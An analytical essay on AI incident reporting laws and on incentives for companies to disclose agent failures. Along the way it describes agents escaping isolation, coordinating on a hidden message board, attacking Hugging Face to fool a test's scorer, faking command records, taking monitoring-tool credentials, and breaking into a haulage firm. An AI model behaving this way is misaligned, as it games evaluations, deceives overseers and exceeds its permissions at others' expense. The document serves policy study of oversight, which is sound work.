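Anthropic's report on the visa applications is the strongest evidence against the view that companies disclose only what others are about to reveal. Discovery was so unlikely that, under the reporting condition, Anthropic would have been better off staying silent unless it expected a cover-up to do it far more harm than the truth. It had some reason to expect this, since OpenAI was being criticised all over the world during the same weeks for its delay in Australia, and the leading developers had recently signed a safety accord with the White House. Anthropic's managers may also have thought it right to report. One case can't show which of these motives led to the report, but it shows that a company can voluntarily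 disclose a failure that outsiders were very unlikely to discover.

OpenAI has since made some voluntary disclosure routine. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues that accompanied the framework. This is an improvement on leaving each decision to whoever is handling the incident. But OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, and by that date it had known about the Medicare breach for over a month without making it public. Australian officials were still preparing their own announcement and may have preferred that OpenAI wait.

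### The incidents that are missing

Any comparison of disclosure times is skewed because it leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed. Suppose a company alone knows about ten incidents, discloses four of them after 30 days each and never discloses the other six. The public record will show an average delay of 30 days. Incidents that outsiders discover are much less likely to be missing from the record. The true gap in companies' candour between incidents only they know about and incidents outsiders discover could therefore be much wider than the 2026 cases suggest.

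The same problem makes it hard to say whether agents became more dangerous during the year. Most of the known cases became public between July and October, but several had happened in May and June. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back to look. A company that searches its old logs for the first time will probably find a cluster of incidents, as BD did when it went through its service records.

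Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 public disclosures about AI agents from 2022 to 2026 in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They started with 602 candidates from databases, security advisories, research papers, court records and the press, and merged duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked every record. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest. They warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

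The reason is simple arithmetic. If agents carry out N tasks, a share f of the tasks fail, and companies or researchers disclose a share d of the failures, the number of disclosed failures is

n = N × f × d

The registry shows, at best, how many failures each company disclosed. Calculating a company's failure rate also requires knowing how many tasks its agents carried out and what share of their failures it disclosed, both of which vary from company to company. Suppose one developer's agents carry out 100 million tasks and fail 100 times, and the developer discloses 50 of the failures. A rival's agents also fail 100 times, but in only 10 million tasks, and the rival discloses five of the failures. The first developer will appear in the registry ten times as often, although the rival's agents are ten times as likely to fail.

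The share of records that involve harm is also an unreliable measure of risk, because it depends on which publishers are included. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the others are demonstrations by security researchers, who look for weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records. Without it, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%.

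Late disclosure also makes the registry incomplete. Kumar and colleagues stopped collecting data on 5 September 2026, too early to include the RubyGems incident, the Medicare breach or the visa applications, even though all three began in May or June. Anyone who used the registry to judge how agents behaved that spring would have missed them.

The registry can reveal kinds of failure that developers forget to test for. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker planting instructions for the agent to follow. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as an agent that deleted data while doing its ordinary work. The haulage break-in would belong in this group.

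Of those 92 failures, 87 caused actual harm. In aviation, by contrast, near misses vastly outnumber accidents. Agents are very unlikely to do harm nearly every time they go wrong unprovoked, so companies probably seldom disclose the harmless failures they notice.

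## What do AI reporting laws require, and do they reward candour?

Companies that build the most powerful AI models must report some failures to the authorities in the EU and California, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois. Most of these duties apply only after serious harm, and the laws offer companies little reward for reporting earlier. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so the American state laws probably didn't cover them, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU law did.

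### Who must report, and when

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses. The table lists the European and American duties.

| Law | Applies from | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Death, injury or catastrophic damage, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
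| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |
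| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, probably December 2027 | Developers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days, ten after a death, two in the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | December 2027 | Deployers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | Immediately |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for the other state laws. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the chance that a report becomes public, q, should be fairly low.

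An incident report under SB 53 need not be detailed. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A company could complete it without mentioning when its engineers first noticed the problem or whether something similar had happened before. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban might cover a report that misleads by omission, but only if the omission concerns catastrophic risk.

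Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A developer might include a near miss in a summary, but the law doesn't require this.

New York's law requires reports to contain the same information as California's. According to IRMI, an insurance research organisation, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer can't sue a developer merely for failing to report.

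New York's 72-hour deadline may not bring earlier reports than California's 15-day deadline, because the two start at different points. New York's runs from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. California's runs from discovery. OpenAI's staff noticed agents escaping in late May and on 20 July connected them with the Hugging Face break-in. If both laws had applied, and the first escape had counted as the incident, California's deadline would have fallen in mid-June and New York's on 23 July.

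Neither deadline would have helped the Philadelphia police, who received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so only a duty to search its logs sooner would have shortened it.

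The EU's Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to score borrowers or choose job applicants. It addresses two problems that the state laws leave open. A developer may send an incomplete first report, so wanting to finish an investigation doesn't excuse a delay like OpenAI's in Australia. The developer also must not alter the system before telling the authorities if the change could spoil a later investigation, so it couldn't update a faulty system overnight and report it the following week.

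The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, an awkward description for a duty triggered only by harm. In 2025 the Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Article 27, a duty on deployers in the same section of the Act as Article 26. Article 73 will probably have little effect before then either, because it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

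Australia may add rules of its own once the taskforce that OpenAI promised after the Medicare breach has made its proposals.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
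- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both kinds of conduct among the possible sources of catastrophic risk. But the agents injured nobody, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. California officials said the break-in fell below their threshold. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta concluded that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold.

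Deception is the only item on the list that doesn't require actual harm, so a near miss is reportable only if it involves deception. Agents that obtain login details for a monitoring tool, as OpenAI's did, are at least close to deception. But the escape happened during a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived it, whether the test was meant to provoke that, and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A company can answer all of these questions in its own favour without saying anything false.

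The EU's threshold is lower. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers failures that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article to support nearly the opposite view, that the definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover the break-in because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance, which isn't binding, favours Herbosch's conclusion because it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but a less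 willing company could have argued that it had no duty to.

The definition is open to interpretation. OpenAI, for example, filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, and Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require one.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A legal analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap, because the models that got loose in 2026 were still in internal testing. It also notes that the Illinois law names development as a trigger. SB 53 likewise applies from the start of training.

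California's law covers a model in testing but requires a report only when the harm is close to catastrophic. The EU's law requires reports of lesser harm but may not cover a model in testing. The Hugging Face break-in may have fallen outside both laws.

### Has the EU opened an investigation?

The AI Office had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026, although press reports have disagreed about this. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most powerful models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

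The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests for information. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported these requests as an investigation of the two companies, and Fischer and Presta later wrote that the AI Office had opened one.

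A Commission spokesperson then said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But formal cases could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would let the Commission act even if the companies had no duty to report the break-ins, although lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal research to that extent.

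Requests like these can produce more candour than the reporting duty. A company that decides an event falls below the threshold can stay silent, but once the AI Office asks how many incidents there were, the company has to give a number. The Commission can fine a company under Article 101 of the Act for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The office could ask these questions because it already knew about some of the incidents, in OpenAI's case partly from the company's own report.

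### What Washington has asked for

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such breakouts. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the general laws that apply to parts of the problem. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, so this rule may soon apply to it. Every state also requires companies to tell people when certain personal data has been exposed. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed.

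One bill before Congress would require companies to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions.

The White House moved faster, demanding immediate disclosure of incidents in October 2026 without naming a penalty. The president's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. A day later, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary practices for handling failures that occur while companies train and test AI agents.

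These practices have the widest trigger of any measure described here. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Companies can share both with the three agencies. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a report afterwards, which is far more than California's form requires.

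The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, because Anthropic had told its model to work on a practice form. The haulage break-in fits less well, because although the agent got past the haulage firm's security, its own operator had not yet forbidden it to use passwords it found. Under this definition, a company that sets its agents fewer limits will have fewer control incidents to report. The definition would work better if it also covered breaches of limits that any sensible operator would have set.

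### Putting the real fines into the reporting condition

With no fine for what a company reports, the reporting condition becomes

q ≤ p(1 + s/D)

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For New York, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

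The table applies these maximums to the company from earlier sections, assuming annual sales of $4 billion. The company would lose $30 million if a failure became public, and it estimates a 20% chance that a hidden failure would come out.

| Situation | Maximum fine for silence | Highest q at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | None | 20% |
| California | $1 million | 20.7% |
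| New York, later violation | $3 million | 22% |
| EU | $120 million | 100% |

The American fines make almost no difference to whether the company reports. If it reports in California, it will be because it trusts the state to keep the report confidential. The EU's fine is large enough to make reporting worthwhile even if the report is fully public. For a near miss with a 2% chance of coming out, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth of its value, so even the EU's fine would make reporting worthwhile only if at least nine in ten reports stayed confidential.

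But a fine matters only if the company thinks the duty applies. If it saw a one in four chance that the event was legally a serious incident, the EU's $120 million fine would deter it only as much as a certain fine of $30 million, and the highest tolerable q would drop from 100% to 40%. If the event clearly falls below the threshold, the first row of the table applies whatever the maximum fine is. The October practices are voluntary, so that row applies to every company under them. The White House's demand for public disclosure is an even weaker incentive, because q is 100% and s stays at zero until somebody attaches a penalty.

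The calculation also assumes that reporting brings no fine for the failure itself. The EU's first cases may undermine that assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the break-ins that the Commission is now examining, while a developer that kept its break-ins secret faces no such case. Suppose the hypothetical company expected one report in five to become public. Reporting would then cost it an average of $6 million in disclosure losses, while silence would cost $30 million, including the EU's fine. Reporting would be cheaper only if the expected fine for the failure itself were below $24 million, which is equivalent to a 20% chance of the full $120 million. The Commission can keep reporting cheaper than silence by treating a prompt and complete report as a reason to reduce the fine, and by saying so before it decides these cases.

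The laws offer modest protection to companies that report. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In New York, a developer reporting on a model that an unrelated company has modified may describe the limits of its own knowledge, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both provisions make a report somewhat safer to write, but neither reduces a penalty.

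### Deployers and open models

The state laws cover companies that train very large models, but not most of the companies that run them. If the developer had sold its agent to the supermarket chain, and the chain had run it on the night of the break-in, the chain would not have to report under SB 53, however much damage the agent did. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers as a class either. The chain could still report through California's channel for the public, but the office must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review anyone else's.

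The developer of an ordinary commercial agent can see some of what happens on its own servers, but the developer of an open model usually can't see how it is used, because anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Suppose a logistics company downloads such a model, adapts it and sets it to work as an agent. The company has no duty to report, because it has used far less than 10^26 operations itself, and the model's developer, which may have a duty, will never see the company's logs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue for reporting that covers the whole supply chain, with criteria based on how autonomous a system is, where it runs and which tools it can use. They point to a University of Toronto experiment in which openly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices.

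The EU goes further. Under Article 26 of its AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This gives a regulator a second source and makes it riskier for the developer to leave something out. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. But Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. If somebody notices that a credit-scoring model marks down applicants from certain postcodes, that could be reportable, because the Act counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents. An agent that collects freight prices is unlikely to be high-risk, so the haulage break-in would probably fall outside both Article 26 and Article 73.

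### The case for narrow triggers

Legislators had reasons to keep the reporting duty narrow. SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A wider duty also might not have become law. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53, its successor, as taking "a very light-touch approach".

The best practical argument for a narrow reporting rule is that a regulator can investigate only a limited number of reports. Suppose its staff can investigate 200 a year. If a narrow rule brings in 50 reports, all important, they can investigate every one. If a wide rule brings in 5,000, of which 100 are important, and the staff can't tell from the forms which ones matter, they will investigate about four of the important ones. The FDA's device reviewers were in a similar position.

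Large fines can worsen over-reporting by encouraging companies to report anything that might conceivably count. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that the law covers an event and a 20% chance that the event will become public. California's maximum fine adds $10,000 to the expected cost of not reporting, and the EU's, for the company with $4 billion in sales, adds $1.2 million. If a confidential report costs $50,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, and is very unlikely to leak, the company will report the event to the EU but not to California. The EU therefore has a greater need than California to define precisely what companies must report. So far, though, the visible problem in Europe has been missing reports, as with RubyGems.

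These arguments justify a narrow trigger for an urgent report backed by a heavy fine, but not leaving near misses out altogether. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A threshold that excludes the Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with that aim.

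Developers could instead report near misses in a short periodic summary, much as minor crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report. The October practices already contain a usable definition of a near miss. There is little foreign experience to copy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The workload looks manageable. If 40 developers each sent a quarterly summary, the regulator would have 160 documents a year to read, and could ask for the logs behind any that worried it.

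## Can other people's knowledge keep a company's report honest?

Other people's knowledge can keep a company honest if those people have their own reasons to tell the truth and the company can't easily buy their silence. The laws now in force mostly rely on the company's own account and give the regulator little to compare it with. Once a customer, a victim or an engineer also knows what happened, the company has to consider what they might say, although they might also agree to keep it secret.

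### When two companies saw the same break-in

Suppose the developer sold its agent to the supermarket chain, and both companies find records of the haulage break-in, which a law requires each to report. A company that reports it loses $2 million in business. If only one reports, the regulator audits the other, finds the evidence in its logs and fines it $8 million. With the same $2 million in lost business, the silent company loses $10 million in all. If neither reports, nobody else finds out and neither company loses money.

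| | Chain reports | Chain stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | Each loses $2 million | Developer loses $2 million, chain loses $10 million |
| Developer stays silent | Developer loses $10 million, chain loses $2 million | Neither loses anything |

The developer and the chain should each report if they expect the other to, so joint truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But if each expects the other to keep quiet, silence saves each of them $2 million, so joint silence is also an equilibrium, and both companies prefer it. The developer should report only if it thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the chain will. A fine of $38 million would lower that threshold to one in twenty, but joint silence would still be an equilibrium.

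The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) credits Maskin with the first general answer to how a designer can remove such bad equilibria. In this game, the regulator can do it by paying $3 million, out of the other company's fine, to a company that reports alone. If the chain stays silent, the developer now gains $1 million by reporting, and if the chain reports, the developer still loses less by reporting than by staying silent. Joint silence is no longer stable, and since both companies then report, the regulator never has to pay. The regulator should pay only after confirming the report from the logs, or companies will invent break-ins.

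Maskin gave a general answer in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which had circulated since 1977. The answer depends on a condition called monotonicity, which requires that if an outcome is right in one situation, it is still right after any change that doesn't make anyone like it less compared with the alternatives. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, show that no rules can remove all the bad equilibria unless the designer's goal meets this condition.

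A safety regulator's goal can easily fail this condition. The regulator wants to suspend an agent that broke into somebody's system and leave other agents alone. The developer and the chain want the agent left alone whether or not it broke in. Because their wishes don't depend on the facts, no way of questioning these two companies can get the facts from them. The regulator needs either evidence, like the logs in the game above, or a witness whose wishes do depend on what happened. The haulage firm is such a witness, because it wants the agent stopped if the agent broke in and otherwise doesn't care.

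With three or more participants, monotonicity is enough if the goal also satisfies "no veto power", meaning that an outcome is acceptable whenever all but one person like it best. Under the rules Maskin constructs in his proof, everyone states what happened, and if they all agree, the designer acts on it. A lone dissenter gets a different outcome only if, according to the others' story, that outcome is no better for the dissenter. People therefore have a reason to contradict the others only when the others are lying. This test is useful for judging tips, but a regulator could hardly accept "no veto power" when two of its three witnesses are the companies involved, because any outcome both companies liked best would then count as acceptable.

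Two witnesses are harder to handle than three, because when they disagree, nobody can tell from the reports alone which one is lying. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that rules with up to three successive stages can work even with two participants, under fairly mild conditions. However, Maskin and Sjostrom warn that mechanisms that threaten very bad outcomes fail if the participants can renegotiate those outcomes. A regulator that threatened to withdraw both companies' products whenever their accounts differed would probably not carry out the threat. These results assume that every participant knows exactly what happened.

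### A bet on what others will say

A second party can help keep a company's report honest even if it only knows something related to what the company knows. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders have information about one another that the seller lacks. They identified when a seller can use this to earn as much, on average, as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. Similarly, a regulator that relies on the company alone may have to offer it a concession to learn what it knows, and a second party's related information can make that concession unnecessary.

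The method amounts to a bet. Suppose an unsafe agent has an 80% chance of causing a complaint from an outside firm within a year, and a safe one has a 20% chance. Any developer that says its agent is safe must accept a bet that it will receive $1 million if no complaint arrives and pay $4 million if one does. On average, a developer with a safe agent breaks even, while one with an unsafe agent loses $3 million and so won't claim that the agent is safe unless the claim is worth more than that.

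The bet deters lying less when complaints are weak evidence of whether an agent is safe. If an unsafe agent had a 22% chance of causing a complaint, the same bet would cost a liar only $100,000 on average. Restoring the $3 million deterrent would require raising the stakes to a $30 million gain or a $120 million loss. A small developer couldn't pay that loss, and a cautious one would refuse the bet even if its agent were safe. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that the result fails if participants dislike risk or have limited funds.

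The regulator also has to know the odds of a complaint. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo note in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* that even slight uncertainty about what bidders believe can leave the best mechanism no better than a simple take-it-or-leave-it offer. For a new kind of agent, nobody knows the odds of a complaint to within a few percentage points. A company might also find out about complaints before it accepts the bet. Larionov's dissertation treats such information gathering, along with collusion, as a way for participants to reach outcomes the designer didn't intend.

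### Scoring a report against later facts

If a company reports probabilities, a regulator can score them against facts that later emerge from other sources. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) applies this to banks that pool their suspicions about money laundering. A bank has reasons to understate a suspicion, because reporting a strong one can lead to costly investigations and reveal its detection methods to rivals, while every bank shares the benefit of the warning.

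Their scheme uses the Brier score:

S = 1 − (ŷ − y)²

Here ŷ is the probability of laundering that the bank reports, and y is 1 if the transfer turns out to be laundering and 0 if it doesn't. If the bank really believes the probability is q, its expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (ŷ − q)²

Only the last term depends on what the bank reports, and it is zero when ŷ = q, so the bank expects the highest score from stating what it believes. A bank that thinks a transfer is 70% likely to be laundering expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 70% and 0.77 if it reports 56%. This difference is small, so the method only weakly discourages modest understatement.

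When the authorities confirm a case, each bank receives credit according to the scores of its earlier reports, and the credit lowers its regulatory penalties. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if, for every bank,

V₀ × Pr(illicit) / (1 − γ) > c + κI

V₀ is the value of detecting a case at once, and γ is the share of that value that survives each period of delay. Pr(illicit) is the share of transfers that are illicit, c is the cost of compliance, and κI is the cost of what the report reveals to others. The reward for accuracy has to outweigh both costs. With a limited number of banks, each still has a slight incentive to understate, but that incentive shrinks as the group grows.

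The "backfiring mandate" of the title is a sharing requirement that leaves society worse off than if the banks had shared nothing. Banks understate their suspicions, so the pooled warnings become worse than each bank's own, yet the banks still pay the compliance costs. But the paper formally proves this only for voluntary sharing without rewards, when competition is intense. Its model of compulsory sharing assumes full and honest reports, and the paper proves only that the costs can make compulsory sharing worse than the scheme with rewards. In the simulations, which use synthetic data, compulsory sharing helps slightly rather than backfiring. It achieves 56% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 54% for no sharing and 87% for the scheme with rewards.

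The assumptions fit rare AI incidents poorly. One is that the truth comes out equally often whatever the bank reported. Laundering may surface through a court case or an audit, but a near miss at an AI company usually surfaces only if the company reports it, so a company could usually avoid a bad score by staying silent. Another is that investigations respond to the pooled reports of many firms, so that one firm's candour hardly affects its own costs. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and a report of a break-in sends investigators straight to the company that filed it.

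The reward is also weaker for rare events. If γ is 0.9 and one transfer in a hundred is illicit, the left side of the condition is a tenth of V₀. If one agent run in 100,000 led to an incident, the left side would be a ten-thousandth of V₀. Scoring would work better for frequent failures that outsiders can measure. For example, a developer could forecast each quarter how often its agents will exceed their permissions, and a regulator could score the forecast against an independent test.

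### Victims, evaluators, customers and cloud companies

The public has learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms themselves, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI. Wei and Heim describe incident reporting as open to users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident.

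Victims have the best reason to speak up, and Hugging Face did so before OpenAI did. But a victim may not notice the break-in, as happened with the haulage firm, or may not want its customers to know about it.

Outside evaluators can interpret what they see, and a government evaluator depends less on the developer's goodwill than a private laboratory that hopes for another contract. A customer like the supermarket chain knows what it asked the agent to do and what result it got, but it may not know what the agent did in between. The customer may also share the blame for the failure.

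A cloud provider, which rents out the computers that agents run on, can see who rented a machine and how much traffic it sent. In a 2023 paper published by GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require these providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Verified identities would help investigators after a complaint, but they would reveal less about an agent that quietly misuses one password, because that looks like normal business to the provider. A provider may also hesitate to report one of its largest customers.

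### What would make an engineer speak?

Employees are the best-informed witnesses, and for many near misses they are the only ones. If each of the four engineers in the chat channel has an independent 3% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that the break-in is exposed rises from 2% to about 13%. With no fines, the reporting condition then holds as long as the chance of the company's own report becoming public is no more than about 13%, rather than 2%. The engineers' choices are unlikely to be independent, though, since each may wait for another to speak. The company can also respond by telling fewer employees about its failures.

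California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These protections are about as narrow as the reporting duties, so the engineers in the haulage case might have to rely on California's broader protection for employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

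In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) analyze how penalties for a company and its employees should work together. In their model, an employee can do something convenient but harmful, such as skipping a slow safety check. The employer can use pay to prevent this, for instance by giving a bonus when no accident occurs, or it can tolerate the shortcut. The authority audits some of the firms that have accidents, and employees can confess before any accident happens.

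When an employee confesses, the authority should reduce the employer's penalty but not waive it. The reduction gives employers that tolerate shortcuts a reason to encourage confessions, which saves on audits, and the remaining penalty preserves deterrence. The employee should pay less than they would expect to pay by staying silent, and nothing if employees don't mind risk. Leniency makes the shortcut more tempting to employees, yet Angelucci and Han find that overall deterrence rises without more audits. This is presumably because an employer that tolerates shortcuts can no longer count on its staff to keep quiet.

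Under the model's recommended policy, a company that discovers the misconduct and reports it before the employee does gets a reduced penalty, while the employee gets the full penalty. This gives employees a reason to confess before their employer finds out. Angelucci and Han note that existing schemes often shield employees when the company reports, and that employees are rarely offered a scheme of their own.

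A regulator should be careful about copying this. The employee in the model breaks the rules for personal benefit at the employer's expense, whereas silence about the haulage break-in mainly benefits the employer. Fully punishing individuals might also teach engineers to keep their mistakes out of the chat channel, which aviation's experience suggests would be a serious loss. The more useful lesson for AI is that an engineer's report should earn the company some leniency, though less than the company's own report would, so that managers don't see the engineer purely as a threat.

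### What METR found inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much people can learn when a company lets them in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

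The researchers established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a shared message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that contained some impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 7% of the agents' transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes that the researchers found were small experiments.

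The researchers also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A regulator could use the same technique, because a company that removes an event from one record may forget to remove it from another.

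But both records came from OpenAI, which collected the message board's contents on 20 July, after its agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another of OpenAI's models, to analyze most of it. Some of the attacking agents ran on that model too, and the researchers weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had misled them.

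The agreed scope mattered more for judging OpenAI's honesty. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used since May. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents and the test. These did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. The outside team could say a good deal about what the agents did, but almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew and when. A regulator needs that information to tell whether a company reported late.

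OpenAI also wrote its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The researchers did not see it before publication or check its claims. It describes the main model as a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. That could put the model outside the EU's AI Act, but Wijk and colleagues only repeat the statement and attribute it to OpenAI.

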